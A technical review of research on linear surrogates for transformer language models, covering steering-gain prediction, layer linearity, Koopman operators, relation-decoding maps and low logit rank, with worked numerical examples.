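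Moon also ranks the units by importance, but the ranking is harder to trust. His C includes only direct connections to the output, so every first-layer unit has zero observability. Yet a first-layer unit ranks highest in the one-input network, because with a single input his importance scores depend on the units' sensitivity to that input and not on which of them affect the output.

The limit on the number of directions also applies to GPT-2. The pushes are the inputs, and the concept score is a single output, so for any one prompt a surrogate needs only one number at each layer. In the three-number example, this number is the first entry of the change plus half the second. After the first layer, the change (1, 0.4, 0) gives 1.2, which is the final change in the score. In general, the number is the dot product of the change with the derivative from the backward pass.

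A small state was therefore bound to exist for each prompt. The prompts in a task can't necessarily share the same 32 directions, because their Jacobians differ. But sharing them is easier than the drop from 1,280 to 32 suggests, because a push at each earlier layer can contribute at most one direction at a given depth. If every prompt had the same Jacobians, 12 directions would be enough for exact gains in GPT-2, and 36 in GPT-2-large. The high agreement in GPT-2-large is probably evidence that a push passes through the layers in similar ways for prompts from one task.

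### What the correlations leave out

Nettasinghe and Joseph compare the average of the predicted profiles over one set of prompts with the average of the measured profiles over another. If two prompts have true gains of 1 and 3 at some layer, and the surrogate gives 3 and 1, both averages are 2. The results therefore show that the surrogate predicts a task's typical profile, but they don't show how well it predicts individual prompts. The held-out prompts also come from the same task and use the same template, so the test provides little evidence about steering when either changes.

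For some tasks, a high Spearman correlation is also easy to get. If the gain rises steadily with depth, the layer number alone has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the profile. Plateaus and dips are harder to predict, and Pearson correlation is more demanding. A better baseline would assume that layers pass on a push unchanged, so the predicted gain would be the dot product of a layer's concept direction with the top layer's. Comparing the surrogate with this baseline would show how much the Jacobians contribute.

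Both correlations stay the same if the predictions are rescaled or shifted by a constant offset. If the true gains are 1, 2 and 2 and a surrogate predicts 11, 12 and 12, both correlations are 1. A schedule based on those predictions would need an energy of 0.0952 to reach the target of 0.9, nearly as much as a uniform schedule. The energy results make such a large offset unlikely in GPT-2-large, but they do not rule out an error in scale, because the researchers adjusted the overall size of each schedule in the real model.

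The largest gap is between the score and the text. The score measures movement along an internal direction, and a shift of 0.2 may not change a single word that the model writes. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) steered the sentiment of text from a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens across a passage instead of writing from left to right. Sentiment was easiest to detect in the hidden states of layers 8 to 11, but steering changed the output more at layers 5 to 7. Going from one extreme of steering strength to the other changed the share of positive texts by 74.2 percentage points at layers 5 to 7 and by 59.8 points at layers 9 to 11. That model works differently from GPT-2, but the result is a reason to measure gains on generated text as well.

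A linear approximation also becomes less accurate as pushes get stronger. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), the terms it neglects grow with the square of the push, so doubling the push makes them about four times as large. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove for a simplified language model that the probabilities of most tokens first rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. The probabilities of tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than those of related tokens. Tests on eleven language models supported these predictions. An engineer looking for the best strength needs to know where the peaks are, and cannot find them from a gain measured with small pushes.

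### Larger and newer models

The scaling claim is based on three sizes of one model family from 2019. The comparison leaves out the family's fourth and largest model, which has 48 layers. The mean Spearman correlation rises by only 0.04 from GPT-2 to GPT-2-medium, and nearly all the improvement comes in the step to GPT-2-large. Nettasinghe and Joseph also report that some tasks were already predictable in the smaller models, while others became much more predictable only in GPT-2-large.

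Part of the rise could come from the measure itself, since the models differ in depth. Suppose a surrogate ranks all layers correctly except that it puts the layer with the highest gain last. The Spearman correlation is then 0.54 with 12 layers and 0.84 with 36. A surrogate that fails at one or two layers would therefore score better on the deeper model, even if its errors were no smaller.

The smallest model may have weaker results because its Jacobians vary more between prompts or because its concept directions are less reliable. Keeping too few directions is an unlikely cause, since 32 is more than twice the model's number of layers. Nettasinghe and Joseph similarly suggest that greater width may make the Jacobians more stable and that larger models may form clearer concept directions, but they say that their results do not prove this. Running the smaller models with all directions kept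 would help identify the cause, because any remaining error could not come from the compression.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the scaling result on newer models. Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, would be a good place to test it. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) measured how layers in Pythia models respond to small changes and found that training makes each layer stretch these changes more, while the directions that successive layers stretch become less aligned. A surrogate for these models would probably also need a different set of directions at each layer.

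The closest work on newer models is *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, by Julian Skifstad, Xinyue Annie Yang and Glen Chou. They steer eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and judge the results by the generated text. They use full-width Jacobians instead of 32 directions, so their experiments support linear models of the layers but do not test the compression or its improvement with size.

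At each layer, Skifstad and colleagues measure how far the hidden state is from a target along a concept direction. They then use the Jacobians of the later layers to choose a push that balances the remaining error against the size of the push. For Llama-3-8B, this reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12%, while a simpler controller with the same target but no Jacobians reached 0.66%. On a set of highly toxic prompts, however, the simpler controller removed more toxicity at mild steering strengths, though its text often became incoherent at high strengths.

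Skifstad and colleagues also compared the Jacobians of 50 prompts at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the directions that dominate the Jacobians' outputs reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. They consider the Jacobians similar enough across prompts to compute them once, at the average hidden states of a set of example prompts, and reuse them for every new prompt.

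## One linear model for many prompts

Skifstad and colleagues reuse one set of Jacobians for every prompt, but only to choose a push, and the full network still computes the hidden states. A surrogate that replaced this computation would have to predict the hidden states using the same matrices for many prompts.

### Matching one layer to the next

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a matrix can turn the hidden states before a layer into the ones after it. For each layer, they collected the hidden states of many tokens, subtracted the average, and rescaled the whole set so that its squared entries sum to 1. With the earlier states in the rows of X and the later ones in the rows of Y,

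linearity score = 1 − (sum of the squared entries of XA − Y)

where A is the matrix that makes the error smallest. A score of 1 means that one matrix reproduces the layer exactly for all these tokens. Models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families had scores close to 1, typically about 0.99.

Copying the old hidden state can score this highly. If a layer adds a vector a tenth as long as the hidden state, a copy has a squared error of about 1%. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that layers add little compared with the existing hidden state. When they fitted a matrix to the added part alone, the scores fell considerably. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the same measure to models that process images as well as text, and also includes a version without the copied part.

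Razzhigaev and colleagues could remove a few of the most linear layers with little loss of accuracy, and they reduced the loss further by replacing those layers with matrices trained to imitate them. But the part that a matrix can't predict also seems to matter. In another experiment, they trained small models with a penalty that pulled the hidden states of neighbouring layers together. The parts that the layers added to the hidden state became less linear, and the models improved. The average score of a 650-million-parameter model on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, a few tokens also had errors far above the average, which a single score for the layer doesn't show.

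### Directions that layers share

Even if every layer were linear, the surrogate would still need a separate matrix for each one. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, examined how much the layers have in common. They computed layer Jacobians in more than 30 open models, leaving out the identity matrix that comes from copying the old state. They split each Jacobian into rank-1 pieces and checked whether the leading directions of one layer also split another layer's Jacobian into separate pieces. These directions largely did so in trained models but not in untrained ones.

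One matrix could describe the whole stack if alignment were perfect, each direction had the same singular value s at every layer, and the input and output directions coincided. The part of a hidden state along such a direction would then grow by a factor of (1 + s)ⁿ over n layers. Over 36 layers, it would grow 31-fold with s = 0.1 but only double with s = 0.02. Aubry and colleagues found that hidden states grow roughly exponentially with depth in most trained models.

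The paths through the layers are still far from straight. On a scale where a straight line scores 1, trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. A path of 36 equal-length steps in random directions would score about 6.

Across models, alignment was more closely related to benchmark results (R² = 0.8) than parameter count or depth was. In two Pythia models, it increased during training and was strongest between neighbouring layers. Farid, by contrast, found that the directions stretched by successive layers in Pythia become less aligned as training proceeds. The results may depend on how each study measures alignment, such as whether it leaves out the copied part.

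The evidence is also incomplete for a surrogate that covers many prompts. Aubry and colleagues compare layers and tokens within a prompt, so their result does not show that two prompts share a matrix. Skifstad and colleagues compared prompts directly and measured similarities of about 0.5 to 0.8, which suggest only partial overlap.

### Bundles of trajectories

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) model a collection of prompts as a group instead of following each one separately. They cut Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of passages of 50 tokens, ran them through GPT-2-medium, and recorded the last token's hidden state after each of the 24 layers. Each passage's hidden states trace a path, and together the paths form a bundle that moves, turns and widens from layer to layer.

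The researchers tested how many dimensions the bundle needs by computing its main axes at each layer, keeping only the part of each hidden state along the first few, and discarding the rest as it passed through. When they kept 256 of the 1,024 dimensions, the average KL divergence from the model's original predictions was about a tenth of the divergence between predictions for unrelated passages. The axes change direction from layer to layer, so no fixed set of 256 directions works for the whole network.

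Their rule for moving a hidden state x from layer t to a later layer t′ is

x(t′) = R(t′) · Λ · R(t)ᵀ · x(t) + w

R(t)ᵀ expresses the hidden state in terms of the bundle's axes at layer t. Λ stretches each coordinate by the ratio of the bundle's sizes along the matching axes at the two layers, and R(t′) turns the result to the new axes. The last term, w, is random noise. The network itself involves no chance at this stage, so the noise stands for everything the linear rule misses, including what attention brings in from the other 49 tokens. The errors roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance in each coordinate of

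0.64 × exp(0.18 × t′)

This variance grows by about 20% per layer.

The predicted bundle looks much like the real one. A linear classifier trained to tell predicted hidden states from true ones was right 46% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sarfati and colleagues also extended the rule to points between layers, giving an equation for random motion in continuous time. Simulations over four layers closely matched the bundle's true shape along its leading axes.

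Much of this agreement follows from how the rule is built. It uses the bundle's axes and sizes at both layers, but not where each passage moved. Suppose three passages are at positions 1, 2 and 3 along an axis, and the next layer moves them to 6, 4 and 2. The bundle's size, the square root of the sum of squares, doubles, so the rule predicts 2, 4 and 6. The predicted and true sets contain the same positions, so no classifier could tell them apart, but the rule puts the first passage at 2 when it is at 6. Without the noise term, the rule always reproduces the bundle's mean squared size in every direction, however the network rearranges the passages.

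The variance of the noise depends on the layer being predicted but not on the starting layer, so predicting layer 24 from layer 23 is on average no more accurate than predicting it from layer 12. A rule that captured how individual passages move should do better over one layer than over twelve. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a text may lie in its deviation from the average path. If so, the noise term contains most of what a user would want to know about a particular prompt.

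The bundle's behaviour depends on training. With random weights, the paths are straight and nearly parallel, and the formula for the noise fails. When the researchers reset only the upper 12 layers, the hidden states stopped travelling after layer 12 and only spread out. Passages of random tokens follow a path close to that of real text, but a linear classifier can separate the two at every layer. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models show a pattern similar to GPT-2's, except that in Mistral and Llama 3.2 the errors at the last layer are much larger than the formula predicts.

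### From a subject to its answer

A shared linear rule can predict individual answers if all the prompts ask the same kind of question. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested 47 relations, such as the instrument a person plays or the colour of a fruit. Most of their results are for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", they take the hidden state s at the end of the name, usually from a middle layer, and predict the final hidden state that leads the model to "trumpet":

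predicted final state = βWs + b

To obtain W, they compute the Jacobian of the final state with respect to s for eight example subjects and average the results. The vector b is the average of what remains when Ws is subtracted from the final state. With β = 1, the prediction for a new subject is an average over the examples:

average of [final state of example + Jacobian × (s − s of example)]

The first term is the same for every new subject. If it dominates, the map assigns nearly everyone the same instrument. Hernandez and colleagues found that the Jacobians underestimate how far the final state moves, so they set β above 1, which strengthens the term that depends on the subject.

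The measure of success is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model have the same most likely next token. It covers only facts that the model gets right, and only the first token of each answer. The map was faithful for most subjects in 48% of the relations. Simpler rules, including adding a fixed vector to s and fitting a linear regression to eight examples, did worse. No method exceeded 6% faithfulness for company CEOs, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

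The researchers also used the map in reverse to calculate how to change the hidden state for "Miles Davis" so that GPT-J would answer "guitar", and then made this change in the real model. Such edits often worked. In almost all relations, they succeeded more often than the map correctly predicted the model's answers.

A map can also be useful when it disagrees with the model's output. If a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J usually continues with "Oslo" the third time. Across 11,891 prompts with this kind of repetition, the model's top choice was correct 2% of the time, while the map applied to the subject's hidden state was correct 54% of the time. The map can therefore reveal knowledge that the model does not express, but it fails to predict what the model will write on these prompts.

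### Why some relations work

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations with very many possible answers, such as names of people or companies, may need a more complicated computation. Morphological relations, which connect different forms of a word, are easier. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, report 90% faithfulness on these relations using a linear map without the added vector b.

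In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps were more than 70% accurate on relations they were not made for. For example, the maps for the country of a city and the country of a dish seem to extract a general "country of" property. Because the maps overlap in this way, they can be compressed heavily. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers, but a combined model with fewer than a million gave more accurate answers. Part of that gain comes from training, because the combined model was trained on the correct answers, while the original maps use only eight examples each and no such training.

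A relation may also look linear because most subjects have the same answer. On a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed model was right for 42% of new subjects, compared with 30% for always giving the relation's most common answer. Christ and colleagues score against the truth, not against the language model's own output. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), which uses the language model's own answers, affine maps for 28 relations beat the most common answer by 33 to 37 percentage points. Shared answers therefore explain only part of the success.

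*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict which relations a linear map can describe. On OLMo-3-7B, maps were faithful for 87.5% of subjects when the relation was a country's capital, but for only 7.5% when it was a person's father. The researchers built a separate linear readout from prompts of the form "France is known for", without using information about which relation they would test. They then checked how highly this readout ranked the model's eventual answer. Over 28 relations, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness.

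Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is easy to decode mainly when the subject's hidden state already makes the answer prominent. They cite earlier work by Jack Merullo and colleagues, which similarly found higher faithfulness when subjects and answers often appear together in the training data. The exceptions suggest that the number of possible answers also matters. Maps predict the gender of a name better than expected from the readout, since there are only two possible answers, but they do worse than expected for parents and chief executives.

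Scoring only the first token can also overstate a map's accuracy. When asked which university a person attended, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that token without identifying the university.

### Fitting one operator to a topic

The relation maps go from a subject's hidden state to the final layer in one step. With Koopman methods, researchers try to model every step between layers, using a linear rule for how chosen measurements of the state change. The simplest measurements are the hidden state's own entries. In that case, researchers fit a matrix by least squares to recorded pairs of hidden states from consecutive layers, a method called dynamic mode decomposition.

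Kim and colleagues fit a separate matrix to each layer, using pairs of hidden states from before and after the layer for many inputs. They use the matrices to predict whether training will break down, which evidently doesn't require the matrices to reproduce the model's answers accurately. Before training starts, they measure the share of eigenvalues with a size close to 1, which indicates that disturbances die out slowly. A randomly chosen run that later broke down had a higher share of these eigenvalues than a randomly chosen stable run 99.5% of the time.

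Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, use one matrix for all layers and all prompts on a topic. Their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, has 36 layers and 2,048 numbers per hidden state. Their topics are the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. With 100 questions per subject, they fit each matrix to 3,600 pairs and limit its rank to 100.

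Given the true hidden state at one layer, the matrix predicts the state at the next layer with an average error of 18.4% of that next state's length. On five subjects, Kayal and Dashti also tested a "no change" baseline, which simply copies the old state. The errors there were 19.0% for the matrix and 24.5% for copying. The matrix's error is about 22% lower, but it is still nearly four-fifths as large as the average change the matrix has to predict.

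The accuracy varies greatly with depth:

| Step | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Starting vector to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

Kayal and Dashti define variance explained as 1 minus the squared relative error, so a prediction of zero scores 0. The score of 0.99 in the middle layers can be doubted for the same reason as the linearity scores of Razzhigaev and colleagues. The other four steps in the table account for nearly half of the overall average error.

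Kayal and Dashti attribute the poor fit at both ends to strong nonlinearity. Using one matrix for all layers could also produce it, because a least-squares fit gives long vectors more weight. For example, if each hidden state is a single number, and 1 is followed by 1.5 and 10 by 11, the best shared multiplier is 1.104. Its error is 26% for the first pair and 0.4% for the second, even though each step on its own is linear. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so the first layers may have too little weight in the fit. Fitting separate matrices to different parts of the network, which Kayal and Dashti propose as a next step, would help distinguish the two explanations.

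Kayal and Dashti start the prediction at every layer from the true hidden state, so their results do not show how far the predictions would drift if the matrix were applied to its own output through all 36 layers. They also do not describe testing the prediction error on new questions.

Kayal and Dashti tested whether the matrices identify topics by comparing the 50 directions from each matrix that contribute most to the recorded paths. They split each subject's questions into two halves and fitted a matrix to each half. In 97% of cases, the closest match to one half's directions came from the other half of the same subject, compared with about 2% by chance. A subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category, such as humanities, in 72% of cases, compared with 24% by chance. Computer security and econometrics were both close to machine learning, which they suggest may reflect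 a shared kind of quantitative reasoning.

These directions could also differ because the hidden states differ by topic, regardless of the rule that connects the layers. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare their method with a simple average of each topic's hidden states, which might identify the topics as well. Another useful test would be to apply the matrix from one topic to questions from another and measure how much the error rises.

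The choice of measurements had a large effect. Kayal and Dashti also tried replacing the hidden state's own entries with a Gaussian kernel, which describes a state by its similarity to each recorded state. Similarity falls with distance, at a rate the researcher chooses. Across five rates, tested on the same five subjects, the error ranged from 64% to 1,183%, so even the best was far less accurate than copying the old state. Rescaling the hidden states beforehand raised some of these errors and lowered others, but left the error of the plain linear fit at 19.0%. Other nonlinear measurements might still do better, since Kayal and Dashti tested only this type of kernel.

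## A small state recovered from next-token predictions alone

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, use only a model's logits, whereas Kayal and Dashti needed its hidden states to fit their matrices. They ask how many numbers one must keep from a text to compute, with a linear formula, the model's predictions for every possible continuation. Each time step is one token. Because the method doesn't use the model's internals, it works equally well on transformers and on Mamba, which has a different architecture.

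### A table of logits

Golowich and colleagues call the text so far a history and a possible continuation a future. They join each history to each future, give the result to the model, and record the logits of the next token. They then shift each set of logits to average zero over the vocabulary, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The shifted logits form the extended logit matrix, which has a row for every history and a column for every pair of future and next token.

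Consider a model with only two tokens, A and B. Its state is a single number s, which starts at 0. After an A, s becomes 0.5s + 1, and after a B it becomes 0.5s − 1. The logits are s for A and −s for B, so the model tends to repeat recent tokens. This is part of its extended logit matrix, with A as the next token throughout:

| History | No future | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
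| A | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| A, B | −0.5 | 0.75 | −1.25 |

The columns for B as the next token contain the same numbers with opposite signs. Each row shown is s × (1, 0.5, 0.5) + (0, 1, −1), and longer futures follow the same pattern, so the rank is 2 however far we extend the table. Some rows are therefore combinations of others, such as the row for "A, B", which is a quarter of the row for A plus three-quarters of the row for B for every future. Entries also repeat, as in a Hankel matrix, because A with no future is the same text as the empty history with future A.

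A model's logit rank is the largest rank that any of its extended logit matrices has. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) explains why a table of the probabilities of whole continuations would not work as well. A long continuation that is likely after one text usually has almost no chance of following another. The large entries of different rows would therefore hardly overlap, so no row could be a combination of the others. An extended logit matrix instead records what the model would predict next if the continuation had already occurred, however unlikely it was.

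### The limit on a single token's logits

A transformer computes all its logits by multiplying the last hidden state by one matrix. In GPT-2-large, this step turns 1,280 numbers into about 50,000 logits. A table of these logits, with one row per text and one column per token that could come immediately next, therefore has a rank of at most 1,280. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), by Zhilin Yang and colleagues, argues that this limit prevents models from matching natural language, which needs a higher rank. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates the result as a theorem. If the true log-probabilities form a matrix of rank greater than d + 1, a model with d numbers in its last hidden state must give wrong probabilities in at least one context.

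The seminar slides *ReFoRM Reading Group* (Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas, 2026) quote researchers who used the bottleneck to extract the last matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through an interface for under $20. The researchers also recovered the size of the last hidden state of gpt-3.5-turbo.

However, this limit does not constrain the rank for longer futures. In any model with two tokens, once the logits are shifted to average zero, one number determines both, so the table without futures has a rank of at most 1. Suppose such a model assigns an unrelated score to every possible text of 20 tokens. Splitting these texts in the middle gives a table of 1,024 histories and 1,024 futures that can contain any numbers, so its rank can be as high as 1,024. Golowich and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a low rank for single tokens implies no useful limit on the extended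 rank. Mehrotra and colleagues add that a transformer's extended rank can be high in the worst case, so only measurement can show whether a trained model's is low.

### From the table to an update rule

If the table has rank d, then d numbers are enough to summarise each history. A dynamical model also needs a rule for updating those numbers when a new token arrives. Golowich and colleagues prove that such a rule always exists and takes this form:

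logits for token t = Bₜ · (state after t − 1 tokens)

state after t tokens = A(z, t) · (state after t − 1 tokens)

Here z is the token sampled from the softmax at position t. The surrogate has a separate square matrix A for each token and position, and a readout matrix B for each position. It is a time-varying input-switched affine network, or ISAN.

The theorem covers models that generate texts of a fixed length T. A time-varying ISAN with d numbers in its state can exactly reproduce such a model if and only if, for every t up to T, the table of all histories of t tokens and all futures of up to T − t tokens has rank at most d.

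One half of the proof shows that an ISAN with a d-dimensional state gives a table of rank at most d. The logits after a future are the state multiplied by one update matrix per token of that future and then by the readout. The product of these matrices depends only on the future, so every row of the table is a linear function of the d numbers in the state. Subtracting the average logit keeps this relation linear, but converting the logits to log-probabilities would not, because the softmax's denominator is not a linear function of the state.

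For the other half, we choose d basis histories of each length, whose rows can be combined to produce every other row for that length. The state is the list of weights that combine these basis rows into the current text's row. When a token arrives, we append it to each basis history and look up the weights that produce the resulting row from the next length's basis rows. These weights fill the update matrix.

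In the two-token model, the histories A and B can serve as the basis at every length. Let a and b be their weights. Queries to the model show that the row for "A, A" is 1.25 times the row for A minus 0.25 times the row for B, and that the row for "B, A" has weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The rule for a new A is therefore

next a = 1.25a + 0.75b, next b = −0.25a + 0.25b

In the same way, the rows for "A, B" and "B, B" give the rule for a new B:

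next a = 0.25a − 0.25b, next b = 0.75a + 1.25b

The logit of A is a − b. For the text A, B, A, the weights are (1, 0) after the first A, (0.25, 0.75) after B, and (0.875, 0.125) after the second A, so the final logit is 0.75. The original rule also gives 0.5 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0.75. Someone could derive this surrogate from the model's answers without learning that the model stores a number s. They would recover the state only up to a change of coordinates, as Ashby's argument about sealed boxes implies.

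*Input Switched Affine Networks* (Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) had introduced the ISAN as a network that people could analyse. It has one matrix and one added vector for each token and applies the same rule at every position. Because the network has no nonlinearity between tokens, a prediction can be split exactly into contributions from earlier tokens. After A, B, A, the logit of 0.75 is the sum of 0.25 from the first A, −0.5 from the B and 1 from the last A. Foerster and colleagues trained such networks to model text with reasonable results and worked out completely how one of them solved a simple task.

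Golowich and colleagues use the ISAN to describe existing language models rather than training it to compete with them. Their version can change its rule at every position. They show that a fixed rule can do the same with a state that has T times as many numbers. This larger state has T blocks, one for each position, and each new token shifts the contents by one block.

### How fast the singular values fall

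The full table for a real model is too large to compute, so in their main experiment Golowich and colleagues sampled about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia. They took 200 characters from each passage and cut them at a random point between 50 and 200. They used the text before the cut as a history and the text after it as a future, taking histories and futures from different passages.

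With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, even this table would have 10 trillion entries. So for each future, the researchers kept only the 50 tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability after that future alone, leaving about 5 billion entries.

They then computed the table's singular values and sorted them from largest to smallest. The singular value in place i was roughly proportional to

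1 / i^α

with α = 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In OLMo-1b before any training, α was 0.374. Trained OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters had values of about 0.56 to 0.57, which Mehrotra and colleagues list in a convention that doubles them.

The rank needed to approximate a table depends on whether α is above or below 1/2. The sum of a table's squared entries equals the sum of its squared singular values, and here the i-th squared singular value is proportional to 1/i^(2α). The best rank-r approximation keeps the r largest singular values and drops the rest. If α is above 1/2, the sum approaches a limit as the table grows, so a fixed rank captures a given share of it in a table of any size. If α is below 1/2, the sum grows without limit, and the rank needed for a given share grows in proportion to the number of rows.

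But a fixed rank need not be a small one. If the singular values followed the two power laws exactly, a very large table would need these ranks:

| Share of the squared entries captured | Rank for α = 0.536 | Rank for α = 0.374 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 8,600 | 6% of the rows |
| 90% | about 4 × 10¹³ | 66% of the rows |
| 99% | about 3 × 10²⁷ | 96% of the rows |

The real table is probably easier to approximate than this, because the researchers left out the largest singular value when they fitted α. Still, an exponent this close to the threshold gives little assurance that a state of a few hundred numbers will be enough in practice.

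It is also uncertain which side of the threshold the full table is on. Golowich and colleagues found nearly the same exponent in tables with 2 to 16 times fewer entries and expect it to hold for larger ones, but they also note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the table grows. If OLMo-7b's exponent fell by another 0.04, the conclusion would reverse.

The comparison with the untrained model is useful because smooth curves can appear in ranked data for generic reasons. For example, *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) found that the sorted logits of a single prediction follow a simple curve, but so do sorted random numbers from some common distributions. The difference between the untrained model's value of 0.374 and the trained models' values suggests that training changes the table's structure.

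### Errors in the predicted probabilities

An error of 1 in a logit changes the predictions a lot if the token is likely and hardly at all if it is unlikely. Golowich and colleagues therefore also convert each low-rank table back into next-token probabilities and compute the average KL divergence from the model's own probabilities, using only the 50 tokens kept for each future.

For OLMo-7b, Golowich and colleagues show this divergence falling steadily as the rank rises from 5 to 500, staying between roughly 0.6 and 0.1. For scale, replacing the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 with 0.25 each gives a divergence of 0.17. Predicting from the future alone, without the history, did worse than the low-rank tables. The smaller tables gave similar curves, which suggests that the approximation does not depend on sample size.

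The error falls gradually as the rank increases, with no sudden drop. If the model had a linear state of 300 numbers, the error would be zero from rank 300 onward. Because there is no such cutoff, the analyst chooses the order of the surrogate by trading off size against accuracy.

Two features of the experiment probably make the table easier to compress. Because histories and futures come from different passages, most of the joined texts change subject in the middle, and the model may then rely mainly on the later part. The tokens are also chosen without regard to the history. If a history introduces someone called Janardhan, his name may be a likely next token in the joined text but missing from the table. Golowich and colleagues found similar low-rank structure with the 200 most likely tokens and with 50 tokens chosen at random, but neither choice favours names like this one.

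Golowich and colleagues also followed OLMo-1b through training, using about 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures. The error of the low-rank tables dropped sharply early on, then rose slowly towards its final value. This may be because the model learns broad regularities first and later adds distinctions that are harder to compress, but the researchers leave the cause open.

### Relations between histories

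In the two-token model, the relation between the rows for "A, B", A and B holds for every future, but in a real model such a relation might hold only for the futures used to find it. Golowich and colleagues tested this in OLMo-1b with 10,000 histories and about 5,000 futures. They shuffled all the tokens among the futures to produce nonsense, computed a second table from the same histories and these nonsense futures, and compared the relations between rows in the low-rank versions of the two tables.

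They compared the two sets of directions that the columns span by measuring the angles between them. A large share of the angles was close to zero, far more than for random directions, so many relations between histories hold for both real text and nonsense. Different trained models also share many relations, but the untrained model shares few with them.

The rows also reflect meaning to some degree. For each history, the researchers found the other history with the most similar row. This matched a sentence about an airstrip in Nigeria with one about a former Canadian air base, and a sentence about a German submarine with one about a German seaplane. Other pairs have no obvious connection, such as a passage about airline deregulation and one about a Green party.

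The researchers also used these relations to generate text. They chose 50 target histories from Wikipedia and tried to express each target's row as a weighted sum of the rows of 40,000 other histories, using 10,000 futures to find the weights. They then generated 15 tokens without giving OLMo-1b the target. At each step, they appended the tokens generated so far to each of the 40,000 histories, ran the model on them, and drew the next token from the weighted sum of the logits.

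Over five continuations of each target, the resulting probabilities were closer to OLMo-1b's own than those of any baseline. The baselines included the model itself limited to the last five tokens and a version of it from earlier in training. The most informative baseline used weights fitted to the next token's logits alone. It did well on the first token but poorly after that. The full method, by contrast, continued a text about a radio station in Oklahoma with the station's owner and a simulcast, as a real article might. A single-token table evidently does not contain the relations needed for longer text.

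This test supports the claim that the relations carry over to text outside the table, but it does not show that a small model can replace the large one. Each new token takes 40,000 runs of OLMo-1b, and finding the weights also involved running the model on the target followed by each future. Accuracy generally improved at later positions. Golowich and colleagues think this is because later tokens depend more on recently generated text, which the model reads directly.

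### Learning the rule from samples or queries

Golowich and colleagues show that finding an unknown ISAN from the text it produces can be infeasible even when its state has only two numbers. Their example is a source that writes n random bits and then one more. The last bit is 1 if the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd and 0 if it is even, except that the source flips it with a fixed probability below one half. To produce the last bit, the source only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so every table of its logits has at most two distinct rows. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can find the secret positions from samples of such text.

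With logit queries, the same problem is easy. We can give the source n zeros and read the logits for the last bit, then change each zero in turn to a one, leaving the others at zero, and read the logits again. The logits change only if the changed position is one of the secret ones, so n + 1 queries are enough to find all the secret positions.

Golowich and colleagues extend this to every time-varying ISAN. For each text length, their algorithm keeps a list of histories and a list of futures, and searches for a new pair that would raise the rank of the table they form. The rank cannot exceed d, so the search succeeds at most d times per length. The algorithm then solves for the update matrices, much as in the two-token example. Its running time and number of queries grow only polynomially with d, the vocabulary, the text length and the required accuracy. The match is approximate because the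 algorithm can miss histories that rarely occur.

This proof assumes that the rank is exactly d, which the measurements do not show for any real model. Six weeks later, Golowich and colleagues proved a version of the result for approximate rank. They say that a model has ε-approximate logit rank d if tables of rank d match its logits with an average absolute error of at most ε, for histories and futures typical of the model's own text. They give an efficient algorithm that learns such a model from logit queries if ε is small enough.

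The weights in the state can grow exponentially as the text gets longer, and small errors grow with them. The new algorithm avoids this by solving for the weights at all positions together and limiting their size. It also checks its predictions against freshly sampled futures. If one reveals an error, the algorithm adds that future to its list and starts again.

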